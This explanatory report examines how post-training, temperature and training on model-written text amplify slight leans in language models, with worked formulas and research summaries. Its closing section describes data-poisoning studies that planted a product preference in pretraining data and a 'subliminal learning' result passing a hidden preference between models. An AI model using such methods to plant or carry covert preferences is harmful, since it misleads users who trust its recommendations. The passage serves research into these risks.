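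To see how training shapes such answers, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models themselves. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable actions, each expressing one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six values, they trained two copies of each model, one towards each side. They used supervised fine-tuning on all three models, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO in separate runs, and Llama-3.1 with RLHF.

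To test the result, the researchers presented new questions with the two actions in both orders and averaged the probability of each action's label. After a small part of the first pass through the training data, the fine-tuned models favoured the trained side on nearly all the new questions, even where the original model had leaned the other way. They also favoured it on questions about work and family, two subjects the researchers had kept out of training. The same preference appeared when the models answered in their own words and another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated the answers on a seven-point scale.

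Dierking and colleagues then told the models which side to take. At first the models could follow either instruction. As training continued, they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the prompt asked for, and a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model made this worse. The models kept the ability to follow the instruction longer in free text, where some could still argue for a view after they had stopped choosing the matching option.

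Most of these failures seem to come from confusion rather than refusal. The models usually failed on the same questions when asked only which action expressed a given value. After a little extra training on such identification questions, the final Llama models went from near zero to over 90 percent both at identifying the action and at following the instruction, while mostly keeping their one-sided default. The two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the format.

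Dierking and colleagues point out that their experiment does not describe any commercial assistant. In most runs every training example favoured the same side, whereas the original argument concerns small majorities. Their main measure is also limited because it counts each question for whichever side has the higher probability. A model that gave the favoured side 51 percent on every question would score 100, and so would a model that gave it 99 percent. The measure therefore shows how widely the training's effect spread across questions, but not how strong the lean became.

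### Model belief and model choice

An audit at temperature 0 can also mismeasure a model's sensitivity to price. In an example from Sun and Zhang, a price cut that raises the probability of Pampers from 49 to 51 percent switches every greedy answer, so the model looks extremely sensitive to price. A cut that raises the probability from 1 to 49 percent changes no answers, so the model looks indifferent.

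They propose measuring the probability instead. In each answer they find the pivot token, the first token that settles which option the model has chosen. In "I would choose Pampers", it is the token that begins the brand name. The *model belief* in option j is then

b(j) = P(j) / (sum of P over all the options)

where P is the probability at the pivot token. This is the model's lean at that point in the text. The *model choice* is the option that the software actually draws.

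At temperature 1 without truncation, the two have the same average over many runs. Given the text up to the pivot, the chance of drawing option j is exactly b(j), so averaging over all the texts that could lead there gives the same total. But belief varies less from run to run:

variance of choice = variance of belief + average of b(j) × (1 − b(j))

The last term is the randomness of the final draw, which belief leaves out.

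Sun and Zhang compared how many runs belief and choices need by running GPT-4o 1,000 times at each of 16 prices for Pampers, all at temperature 1. The variance averaged 0.1109 for choices and 0.0046 for belief, so choices needed about 24 times as many runs for the same accuracy. They also estimated how strongly demand responded to price. To come within 10 percent of the full-data estimate with 95 percent confidence, they needed 5 runs per price with belief and 93 with choices. To come within 5 percent, they needed 16 with belief and 383 with choices.

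The number of runs saved by reading the probabilities depends on how much the text before the pivot varies. If the prompt demands only the brand name, the pivot is the first token and a single run is enough. Reasoning can remove almost all of the saving. In the earlier example, a model argues for A 60 percent of the time and then names the brand it argued for with 99 percent probability. The variance is 0.240 for choices and 0.230 for belief, so reading the probabilities saves only about 4 percent of the runs. Sun and Zhang acknowledge that reasoning models are a difficulty, partly because the company may not disclose the reasoning.

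A temperature below 1 also changes which texts lead up to the pivot, so the average belief can differ from its value at temperature 1 even though the probabilities at the pivot itself are not rescaled.

### How to audit a lean

An auditor who has access to the model's probabilities can measure a lean directly by asking for only a brand name and adding up the probabilities of each brand's common spellings. Without that access, the auditor has to sample answers. For a lean of about 60 percent at temperature 1, a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 370 answers, and a margin of 1 point requires about 9,200. Eight or even forty answers can identify a near-certain favourite but not a slight one.

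A moderately low temperature can help an auditor measure a slight lean, if the auditor knows the setting and a single token decides the answer. Multiplying the observed log-odds by the temperature recovers the original lean. At a temperature of 0.2, a 60 percent lean shows up as about 88 percent, and a hundred answers would place the original between 57 and 64 percent, compared with 50 to 70 percent at temperature 1. The correction fails when an option has several wordings or the model reasons first. It also fails at temperature 0, because the model always gives its top answer and the size of the lean can't be recovered.

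*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for brand audits, divides the variation in answers among random sampling, prompt wording, the model, changes in a model over time, and interactions between these. Repeating a prompt averages out only the variation from random sampling. A thousand answers to "Name a running shoe brand" would measure the lean towards Nike very precisely but would not show that the same models recommend Brooks.

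The effect of wording therefore needs its own test, and temperature matters there too. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures sampling noise by asking each question with 10 random seeds, and measures the effect of wording by asking it in 30 versions at temperature 0. When a question has two possible answers, using temperature 0 can mislead, as it does with prices. If the probability of one answer shifts between 49 and 51 percent across versions, the model's answer flips and wording seems very important. If it shifts between 60 and 99 percent, the answer stays the same and wording seems to have no effect. Comparing probabilities, or sampling each version repeatedly at temperature 1, would show that the second shift is larger.

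The study handles refusals more carefully, recording the noise as undefined instead of zero when a model gives fewer than two valid answers to a question. Otherwise, a model that refused to answer would look like one that always gave the same answer. Brand audits require a similar choice. In 17 percent of replies to Parikh's two-part question, the model did not settle on one brand, and he excluded those replies when he calculated how often models kept the brand they had named.

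Changes over time are the easiest to overlook, because companies update their models and a one-day audit cannot distinguish the effect of an update from noise. *The Dice Roll Method* recommends testing for this drift. That means running the same prompts again at a later date, with the model's version and sampling settings recorded.

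## What happens when sharpened text trains the next model?

If each model learned only from its predecessor's text, a slight lean would compound even at temperatures that hardly change it in a single generation. At a temperature of 0.7, a 60 percent lean would grow to 92 percent after five generations and to more than 99.99 percent after ten. At temperature 1, it would stay at 60 percent, apart from random variation. These figures assume that no human text enters the loop after the start and that each model copies the frequencies in its training text exactly. Experiments with real models confirm that the decoding method affects how fast text deteriorates in such a loop, but they measured the text's quality and variety, not its leans.

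### A loop with no human text

Suppose a model with a 60 percent lean towards brand A answers the shoe question many times at temperature T. Developers then train a new model on those answers alone, and it learns A's share exactly. Decoding divided the log-odds by T, so the new model's log-odds are 0.405/T. When this model writes the training text for a third, decoding divides them by T again. In general,

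log-odds of A after n generations = (original log-odds of A) / T^n

The table gives the resulting lean, in percent, when the first model starts at 60.

| Temperature | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 61 | 62 | 64 | 67 | 76 |
| 0.7 | 64 | 70 | 77 | 92 | over 99.99 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 84 | 96 | over 99.99 | over 99.99 |

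These are the probabilities each model assigns before decoding, which sharpens them once more. After five generations at a temperature of 0.7, the model assigns A a probability of 92 percent and produces it in 97 percent of its answers.

Running the loop for n generations at temperature T has the same effect as decoding once at T^n. Five generations at 0.7, for example, are equivalent to decoding once at about 0.17. A temperature that does little harm in one generation can therefore produce nearly unanimous text in a loop. The preferred option's share passes 95 percent in the sixth generation at 0.7 and in the nineteenth at 0.9. Greedy decoding reaches 100 percent in one generation, and no later change of temperature can undo it, because the next model's training text contains no B.

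Rare options disappear much faster than close rivals. At a temperature of 0.7, an option that starts with 5 percent against a single rival falls to 1.5 percent after one generation and 0.2 percent after two. Over the same two generations, brand B falls only from 40 to 30 percent. A nucleus cut-off of 0.9, applied after the temperature, eliminates B in the fifth generation, when A's share of the text would otherwise have passed 90 percent.

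The formula works only if a single token decides the brand. In the earlier example, B has the 60 percent lean but divides it equally between two spellings, while A has only one. A single step at a temperature of 0.7 leaves B with 57 percent, but in a loop its share falls to 46 percent after three generations and 27 percent after five. This happens because the loop magnifies the lead of the most likely token, which is A's single spelling.

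Differences between prompts also limit how one-sided the answers become. If each new model learns the answers to each prompt separately, repeated training shifts the answers to every prompt towards whichever brand was ahead on it. A's share over all prompts then approaches the share that greedy decoding would have produced in one step. That share was 95 percent when the prompts barely differed and 55 percent when they differed a lot, in the earlier illustration with a bell curve of log-odds. A model that generalises across prompts could end up more one-sided, since the majority brand might spread to prompts where it had been behind.

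Repeated preference training would also shift the model's preference. In the earlier example, where 55 percent of raters prefer A and β is 0.1, training adds about 2 to the log-odds of A. If developers repeated it on every generation of the model and always sampled at temperature 1, the probability of A would rise from 60 to 92 percent, then to 99. This assumes that raters keep favouring A by the same margin and that training reaches its optimum every time. If raters favoured B by that margin, each round would shift the log-odds equally far towards B.

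Without sharpening, A's share changes only by chance. If each model trains on 1,000 answers from the previous one, A's share is typically about 5 percentage points above or below 60 percent after ten generations. With a million answers per generation, the typical deviation is about 0.15 points. One brand would eventually disappear by chance, but with 1,000 answers per generation this would take about 1,350 generations on average. B would be the one left 40 percent of the time.

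### When the old text stays in the dataset

Developers usually add new text to old text instead of replacing it. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of loop. A model first trains on a fixed set of outside data. It then generates an output at some temperature, developers add the output to the dataset, and the model trains again on everything collected so far. The results also hold if the model generates a limited batch between rounds of training.

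For two brands and a model that learns perfectly, their equation reduces to a rule for A's share of the dataset. When the dataset contains k answers, the next one changes that share on average by

(A's share of the model's output − A's share of the dataset) / (k + 1)

At a temperature of 0.7, a model that has learned a 60 percent share for A names A in 64 percent of its answers. If the dataset has 1,000 answers, adding the model's next answer raises A's share by about 0.004 percentage points on average. The steps shrink as the dataset grows, but too slowly for the share to level off while the model still writes A more often than the dataset contains it.

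Marchi and colleagues prove that the outcome falls into one of three regimes:

- At temperature 1, a model that learns without systematic error keeps A's expected share where it started. Chance still moves the share, but a larger initial dataset reduces the movement. With 1,000 initial answers, the final share would usually be within about 3 points of 60.
- Above temperature 1, the options that survive become equally common. Some options may remain stuck near zero, because a higher temperature cannot restore something the model never writes.
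- Below temperature 1, most options approach zero. If the model learns perfectly, a single output comes to dominate from almost any starting point.

The proof for low temperatures relies on the gap between the most and least common options. In any group of options, a temperature below 1 widens this gap unless the two are exactly tied or one has already disappeared. With two brands, a 50 percent share is an unstable balance point, because each round favours whichever brand is above it. The brand that starts ahead normally wins, though chance could reverse a narrow lead while the dataset is still small.

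The theorem gives the long-run outcome but not how soon it arrives. Under the rule above, at a temperature of 0.7 and ignoring chance, the dataset would have to grow to about six times its original size before A's share reached 70 percent, and to about 90 times before it reached 90 percent. If developers instead replaced all the text at each generation, A's share would reach 70 percent in two generations and pass 90 percent in five. Keeping old text therefore slows the process a great deal, even when it cannot change the outcome.

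The result also requires the model to reproduce the frequencies in its data to within a small error. This is hard for a model with a huge number of possible outputs, so Marchi and colleagues suggest applying the analysis to broad categories of output instead. Brands or opinions would be natural categories, but the temperature would then have to favour the most common category every time, and it does not do so when a brand has several spellings.

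Enough outside data can prevent the collapse, but a small amount at each step does not, because it can be treated mathematically as one more minor error. Marchi and colleagues therefore predict that the internet will eventually become useless as training data unless someone preserves a copy from before generative models. They thought it especially unlikely that every model contributing to the public web would write at temperature 1. That has become somewhat more likely since Anthropic and Google restricted the temperature setting, although truncation and preference training can still sharpen the text.

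Temperature 1 is also fragile. Marchi and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily small error can destabilise it, because nothing pulls the share back to its starting value. If every model slightly overestimated the frequency of A, those errors would add up.

### Languages passed from learner to learner

Researchers who study the evolution of language had examined a similar loop years earlier. In iterated learning, one person learns a language from examples and produces new examples for the next learner, who does the same. The researchers wanted to know how human languages come to share features such as regular grammar, and whether those features require strong inborn preferences.

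Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, gave each learner a prior, the probability it assigns to each possible language before hearing any examples. The learner uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the examples and get updated probabilities, called the posterior. Some learners choose a language at random in proportion to the posterior, which resembles sampling at temperature 1. Others always choose the most probable language, which resembles greedy decoding.

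One of their examples has two languages, and every learner's prior gives the first a probability of 60 percent. Each learner hears the previous learner describe one object. Half of the time, speakers of both languages would describe the object in the same way, so the description doesn't show which language the speaker is using. Speakers also make mistakes 5 percent of the time.

If learners sample, the probability of the first language approaches 60 percent, whichever language the first person spoke. The distance from 60 percent shrinks by about three-fifths with each learner, so it is less than 1 percentage point after five learners. Griffiths and Kalish prove that chains of sampling learners converge to the prior in general, as long as a chain can get from any language to any other.

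Learners who maximise choose the first language whenever the example is uninformative, because they then have only the prior to guide them. Under Griffiths and Kalish's formula for this case, about 95 percent of the later learners speak the first language. This share depends on how many examples are uninformative and which language the prior favours, but not on how strongly the prior favours it, so it would be the same for a prior of 51 percent or 90 percent. If every example distinguished the languages, the two would end up equally common, despite the learners' preference for the first.

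Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, modelled maximising learners with a larger set of languages. Each language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, and it is fully regular if all the meanings share a class. The prior makes any one regular language only 1.7 times as probable as any one fully irregular language, equivalent to a 63 percent preference between the two. The four regular languages together have about 2 percent of the prior probability. After transmission through learners who each hear ten examples, their share rises to 58 percent. With only three examples per learner, it rises to 84 percent, because learners with less evidence rely on their prior preferences more often.

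Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) conclude that cultural transmission can turn weak biases into strong regularities across languages. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two studies with a similar result, in which adults learned an invented language from the previous participant's output. Unpredictable variation gradually disappeared over these chains of learners, even though each person had only a weak bias against it. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a similar effect in simple neural networks. In a simulation with 300 generations of ten networks each, the networks' bias towards a common logical property of words like "every" and "some" grew until words with that property emerged from random starting points.

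These chains reveal an assumption behind the claim that a loop at temperature 1 has no systematic push. The formula with T^n assumes that each model copies its training text and has no prior of its own. A learner with a prior moves the answers towards that prior, even without sharpening. Suppose human text favours A by 60 to 40, but every new model starts out inclined towards B, perhaps because developers build each generation from the same base model. A loop at temperature 1 could then drift steadily towards B and eventually lose the human preference for A.

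A larger training set slows this down, because a prior has less influence at each step when there is more evidence. Language models learn from far more examples than the people in these studies. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, prove that a chain of learners can preserve what it was originally taught, instead of ending at its prior, if each learner trains slightly longer, and on more evidence, than the one before.

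### From chains of people to language models

Ren and colleagues applied this theory to language models in 2024. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), Ren's group proved that the convergence result holds for a model that repeatedly learns from its own output, if it learns approximately according to Bayes' rule. Each round then strengthens the influence of the model's prior biases. Their experiments used in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from text in its prompt without any change to its parameters. The experiments support the analogy with human chains, but they did not involve training one model on another's text.

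Guo and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models, on model-written text over ten generations. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages at a temperature of 0.8 with a nucleus cut-off of 0.95, and the researchers trained the next model on them. They always started from the original base model instead of the previous generation's model, so changes could pass between generations only through the text.

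They report that rare variants disappeared before common ones, as they had predicted. The formula above predicts the same order, but so does chance, since a limited sample will sometimes miss rare items. Other properties of the text did not change steadily in one direction. A score for how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammar rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A loop can therefore make language more regular before making it worse, so a test over two or three generations could misrepresent the long-term trend.

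### Six decoding methods over ten generations

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, compared decoding methods using two small models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million). They split Wikipedia articles into chunks of 512 tokens and trained each model to write the second half of a chunk from the first. They trained generation 0 on human text and each of the next nine generations on second halves written by the previous one. The first halves were always human-written.

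The researchers mainly measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so a lower figure means better predictions. Generation 0 scored about 29.3 for GPT-2 and 13.4 for SmolLM2. The researchers also scored the diversity of the generated text by how often a passage repeats sequences of two to four words. Human text scored 89 on this measure.

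| Decoding method | GPT-2 perplexity, generation 9 | SmolLM2 perplexity, generation 9 | GPT-2 diversity, generations 0 and 9 | SmolLM2 diversity, generations 0 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 82.7 | 90.2 | 1 and 1 | 7 and 3 |
| Beam search | 78.1 | 88.9 | 17 and 11 | 7 and 3 |
| Plain sampling | 58.6 | 14.8 | 95 and 100 | 91 and 92 |
| Temperature of 0.9 | 44.6 | 23.7 | 88 and 25 | 83 and 24 |
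| Top-k, k = 50 | 48.4 | 19.0 | 85 and 70 | 83 and 57 |
| Nucleus cut-off of 0.95 | 49.0 | 21.8 | 92 and 87 | 87 and 47 |

Greedy decoding and beam search worsened both models' predictions the most. The text they produced was extremely repetitive from generation 0, so the later models had little variety to learn from. Drayson and colleagues noted that developers rarely use either method for open-ended writing, and left both out of their later experiments.

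The results for a temperature of 0.9 are more relevant to ordinary use. One round of decoding at that temperature changes a 60 percent lean to 61 percent, and the formula predicts 76 percent after ten rounds. The diversity score fell much further, by about 70 percent in both models. A passage contains hundreds of choices, and a phrase is more likely to appear again once it has been used, so small changes at each token probably add up to a much larger change in the whole passage. GPT-2's perplexity was lower at this temperature than with any other method. A developer who monitored only perplexity would have thought it the safest setting for GPT-2, even though it left the text with far less variety than sampling or truncation did.

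With plain sampling, SmolLM2's text stayed close to human writing. GPT-2's text became more varied than human text but less coherent, and its score for resemblance to human writing fell from 90 to 7 out of 100. Unlikely tokens had entered the training text, and the next models learned from them. In the theory of Marchi and colleagues, this kind of accumulated error makes temperature 1 fragile. Avoiding a low temperature therefore prevents one kind of failure but does not guarantee a stable loop.

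None of these scores measures a lean towards a brand or an opinion. A thousand differently worded recommendations of brand A could score well for diversity, and repetitive passages would score badly even if they still mentioned A and B in a ratio of 60 to 40. The study of LLaMA and Mistral has the same limitation, because it measured grammar and word forms. The experiments support the general claim that sharpening accumulates over generations, but not the percentages that the formula gives for a brand. Both studies also fine-tuned existing models on relatively small datasets, and a company training a model from scratch on trillions of tokens may get different results.

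### Using a detector to choose the training text

Drayson and colleagues also tested a remedy for developers who do not know which of their texts came from models. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability q that a passage is machine-written. They then drew training passages at random, with each passage's chance of selection proportional to

(1 − q)^b

where b corrects for the detector's tendency to label too much text as machine-written. With their detector, b comes to about 7.5, so a passage with a q of 10 percent is about 84 times as likely to be drawn as one with a q of 50 percent. They allowed the same passage to appear up to ten times and drew one and a half times as many passages as the pool contained.

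In the main test, half of the pool was human text and half came from the latest model. Training on the whole pool made the models worse over the generations, but training on only the selected passages prevented most of the decline. By the last generation, selection had lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 26 percent with plain sampling and by 4 percent with top-k sampling. The reductions for SmolLM2 were under 3 percent because its models had deteriorated less. The selected mixture worked slightly better than the human text alone, so some of the machine-written passages were useful.

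The method needs human text to select, so it could not work in a completely closed loop. It also depends on the detector's accuracy. The detector classified 95 percent of passages correctly on familiar sources, but 86 percent on unfamiliar subjects and text from GPT-4, a model it had not seen in training. The test does not show how well it would recognise text from the much stronger models of 2026. Brand recommendations are also harder to classify, because a detector relies on how a passage is written. A one-line answer that names a shoe has almost no style to detect, and a person's recommendation of brand A may be identical to a model's.

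## How much compounding survives when human text stays in the mix?

Human text stops most of the compounding. If models write 30 percent of the relevant training text at a temperature of 0.7, a 60 percent preference that people share settles at about 62 percent. A preference that only the models have shrinks by more than half with each generation. Greedy decoding is the exception because it can preserve a preference indefinitely, even if no human text supports it. Current estimates of the share of web text written by models range from a tenth of English pages to half of new articles.

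### A simple mixture model

The model here is an illustration, not a fit to data. Let h be the lean of human text towards brand A, and let s be the synthetic share, the fraction of the relevant training text that models wrote. Let f be the temperature formula, which turns a model's lean into A's share of the text it writes. If each new model copies its training text exactly, then

next lean = (1 − s) × h + s × f(current lean)

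*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) models the training data as the same kind of mixture and concludes that synthetic data is safe only while its share stays below a bound that depends on the task.

With h = 60 percent, s = 0.3 and a temperature of 0.7, the first model names A in 64 percent of its answers, so the second learns a lean of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 64, or about 61 percent. Later models settle at a lean of 62 percent and name A in 67 percent of their answers, so the loop adds about three points to the first model's 64 percent.

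The table shows the lean, in percent, that the models settle at when human text favours A 60 to 40 and the first model has learned that lean.

| Synthetic share (percent) | Temperature of 0.7 | Temperature of 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 61 | 64 |
| 30 | 62 | 65 | 72 |
| 50 | 66 | 75 | 80 |
| 90 | 94 | 96 | 96 |

The greedy column also shows the strongest lean toward A that the next model can learn from the mix, no matter how the synthetic text is sharpened. Even if every model-written text named A, human text naming B would still make up (1 − s) × (1 − h) of the mix, which is 28 percent when s is 0.3. The next model's developers can still sharpen its lean again afterwards.

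At temperature 1, preference training can bring the lean close to the ceiling. Suppose developers train every generation as in the earlier example, with 55 percent of raters preferring A and a β of 0.1. With a synthetic share of 30 percent, the base models settle at a 70 percent lean toward A and the finished assistants at 95 percent.

### A lean that human text does not share

Now suppose human text splits evenly between A and B, but the current model leans 60 percent towards A. Near an even split, the temperature formula has a slope of 1/T, so a model that is one point above 50 percent writes text that is 1/T points above it. Only the fraction s of that text enters the training mix. Each generation therefore multiplies a small excess over 50 percent by

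s/T

The lean fades if the synthetic share s is below the temperature T and persists if s is above it. With s at 0.3 and T at 0.7, a 60 percent lean falls to 54, 52 and then 51 percent over three generations. With the same s and T at 0.2, the lean rises to 63 percent. A model that started at 51 percent would eventually reach 63 percent as well.

Under greedy decoding, any positive s exceeds the threshold, and the lean settles at 50 + 50s percent, where s is the fraction of the text that models write. The lean is therefore 65 percent when models write 30 percent of the text and 55 percent when they write 10 percent.

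Greedy decoding can sustain a lean that human text contradicts. If people favour A by 60 to 40 but the models start out favouring B, greedy models write only B. When the synthetic share s is 0.3, A gets 0.7 × 60, or 42 percent of the training text, so the next model also favours B. This can continue indefinitely whenever models write more than a sixth of the text. At a temperature of 0.7 and the same synthetic share, the models would return to favouring A, because below the threshold the lean can settle at only one level.

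Synthetic text is generated at a mixture of temperatures, and a little greedy decoding is enough to preserve some of a model's slight preference. Suppose models write 30 percent of the training text, nine-tenths of it at temperature 1 and the rest greedily. If the human text is evenly split between A and B, a slight preference for A settles at 52 percent over successive generations.

Preference training has no such threshold, because it can create a preference even when the model starts with none. In the example with 55 percent of raters, the base models would settle at 63 percent and the assistants at 93 percent, even if human text and the first model were both split 50-50.

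The discussion so far assumes that the synthetic text comes from one line of models. On the web it comes from many, and if their preferences differ, they partly cancel out. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, call it an open question whether the damage from training on synthetic text persists when the text comes from many models. Brand preferences may cancel out only weakly, since Parikh found that models from different companies often switch to the same picks.

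### How much of the web models write

The largest study of the synthetic share, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for much of their training text. The pages came from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. The study estimates that 24 percent of pages in the last snapshot contained text that a model had written or edited. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

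Detectors make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag is not the share that models wrote. If a detector flags a fraction F of all pages, wrongly flags a fraction e of human pages and catches a fraction t of machine-written ones, the true share is

(F − e) / (t − e)

Visokay and colleagues built a more elaborate version of this correction. They estimated e from snapshots taken before 2022, when almost any flag was a false alarm, and t from collections of text of known origin. Their main detector, an open model from the company Pangram, wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of the pre-2022 English pages and 28.5 percent of the bilingual ones. It caught 72 percent of the machine-written English text in one collection, but only 36 percent of the machine-written text in other languages.

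A simpler count from the same archive was much lower than Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 33 percent for English-only pages. In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the same open detector on 10,000 English pages from July 2026 and flagged 10 percent of them.

Detector errors probably do not explain the whole gap. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and a detection rate of 72 percent, the formula corrects Pew's 10 percent to only about 13. The corrected figure would reach 33 percent only if the detector missed about seven in ten machine-written pages. Pew also checked its totals against Pangram's commercial detector and found them reasonably close, although Visokay and colleagues report that a later commercial version and the open model tend to miss the same texts. The choice of pages may account for some of the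 rest, because Visokay and colleagues dropped every page with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Their estimate also depends mostly on their first detector, because the second did hardly better than chance on web pages. The evidence is consistent with a machine-written share of anywhere from a tenth to a third of English pages.

Recent pages have a higher synthetic share than the archive as a whole, which includes many pages from before chatbots. In Pew's July sample, 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI writing. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, and Pew warns that they are not a random subset. Dolezal and colleagues found about the same share among new English-language websites in the first half of 2025, using Internet Archive samples and Pangram's commercial detector. The pages they classed as AI-written or AI-assisted were 33 percent more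 similar to one another in meaning than the other pages were. Sharpening would produce this similarity, but so would a narrower range of subjects in the AI text.

The highest estimate comes from Graphite, a marketing agency. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English articles and lists from Common Crawl and averages three commercial detectors. By this estimate, models were the main writers of about half of new articles in early 2025, and the share had barely changed by early 2026. The synthetic share of all pages can still rise while the share of new articles holds steady, because new pages gradually outnumber old ones. If half of new text continued to be synthetic, the share of all text could approach half but not pass it, so it would remain below the threshold for a temperature of 0.7.

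### From the web's average to one topic

In the model, s is the AI-written share of text about the question at hand, which can be well above the web average. Visokay and colleagues estimate that share at 29.5 percent for pages on .com domains and about 6 percent for .edu and .gov. They estimate 27.5 percent for the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6 percent for the most central sites. Text that recommends running shoes is mostly commercial, and much of it consists of the articles and lists that Graphite counted, so half may be a better guess for s than a quarter. For a shoe that went on sale in 2026, s could be higher still, because no reviews of it predate chatbots.

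However, detectors do not show whether the model or a person chose the brand. A runner who asks a chatbot to polish a review of brand B has already chosen the brand, and a shop that orders an article about its own stock decides what the article promotes. Both pages may count as AI text, but neither passes on the model's preference. If models wrote half of the articles about running shoes but picked the brand in only half of those, the relevant s would be a quarter.

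Developers also filter web pages before training, which can raise or lower the machine-written share. If 24 percent of pages are machine-written and the filters keep them at twice the rate of human pages, 39 percent of the filtered pages will be machine-written. At half the rate, the figure is 14 percent. A quality filter might pass machine text because it is fluent or reject it because it is formulaic.

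Graf and colleagues tested how strict such filters are on pages with reader comments, but did not separate human from machine text. Only about 7 percent of the pages passed a series of filters modelled on those used for Olmo 3's training data. A filter for duplicate documents did not change which pages passed.

If a website publishes a thousand identical answers that greedy decoding produced from one prompt, deduplication leaves one. But when the prompts differ, greedy decoding produces a thousand recommendations of A in different words, which deduplication would not remove.

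At a temperature of 0.7, the exact share of synthetic text hardly matters. Across the range of estimates, from 10 to 50 percent, a 60 percent preference in human text settles between 60 and 66 percent. Under greedy decoding, it settles between 64 and 80 percent.

### Adding text or replacing it

Early work on closed loops usually replaced the training text at each generation with the latest model's output. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared this with keeping the original human text and adding each generation's output to it. Models deteriorated when the data was replaced, but not when it accumulated.

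The running example shows why accumulation helps. Suppose the original dataset has 1,000 answers and each generation adds 1,000 more at temperature 1. Each batch brings some random error in A's share, but the nth batch is only 1/n of the dataset, so it adds only 1/n² as much variance as the first. The total variance is then proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

The series never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however long it continues. A's share therefore stays within about 2 percentage points of 60% in a typical run, compared with 5 points after ten generations of replacement. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) also supports keeping all the data, even when nobody labels which of it is real.

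Keeping human text in the mix protects against chance errors but not against sharpening, which pushes A's share in the same direction every time. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* used only sampled text and left deterministic generation, such as greedy decoding, to future work. *Position* (2025) points out that the human share of an accumulating dataset falls towards zero if only models add to it. The synthetic share then passes any threshold below 1, and the sharpening from a low temperature eventually outweighs the human text, as Marchi and colleagues proved.

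The outcome is much milder if people keep writing too. Suppose models write a constant fraction s of the new text each year. The dataset's lean stops changing when the new text favours A as often as the old text does, which is also the condition for a settled lean in the mixture model. Accumulation therefore leads to the same figures as the table above, but more slowly.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing in human data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic fraction shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the result as showing that even 0.1 percent synthetic data can halt a model's progress. Much of the disagreement with the optimistic results is over what counts as collapse. In the brand example, a synthetic share of 0.1 percent under greedy decoding would move the lean from 60 to 60.04 percent. That error limits how accurate the model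 can become, because collecting more of the same mixture would never remove it, but no reader would notice it.

### Leans that someone plants

A preference planted in the training data is the clearest example of one that ordinary human text does not share. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested such preferences by training models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on data that was 0.1 percent planted text, some of which favoured one product over a competitor. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the models still preferred that product in more comparisons than unpoisoned models did. This happened without any special phrase in the prompt, so it could affect anyone who asked about those products.

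Graf and colleagues measured how much of such a shift survives instruction tuning alone. The shift in the base models was about the same at every size they tried. After tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 percent. The decline with size is encouraging, but these models are tiny by commercial standards, and the earlier experiment showed no clear relation between size and how much planted preferences persisted.

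Both experiments counted how often the planted option was the more probable of the two. Like the score that Dierking and colleagues used, this count does not measure the strength of the lean, which affects whether it lasts. If tuning reduced that strength to 15 percent of its original size, a synthetic share of 0.3 and a temperature of 0.7 would multiply the lean by only about 0.06 per generation, and it would vanish almost at once. Under greedy decoding, however, even a 51 percent lean would fill the model's text with the planted brand.

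Planted text can also outlast the models it influences. If it stays on the web, every new crawl collects it again, and it counts towards h. Suppose it makes up a tenth of the text that people wrote or planted on a topic and always favours A, while the rest is evenly split. Then h is 55 percent, and with a synthetic share of 0.3 and a temperature of 0.7, the lean settles at 56 percent. The loop adds only about one point to the five that come from the planted text itself. Ordinary cleaning may not remove planted text. When Graf and colleagues turned planted claims of this sort into synthetic training data, about two-thirds of the claims survived the rewriting.

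Neither experiment trained a second model on the first one's output, so they do not show whether a planted preference passes from one model to the next. The nearest evidence is the research on "subliminal learning" that Xie and Hu describe. Researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. A second copy of the original model, trained on that data, acquired the preference too. Filtering out badly formatted data did not prevent this, but the effect disappeared when the two models came from different original models.

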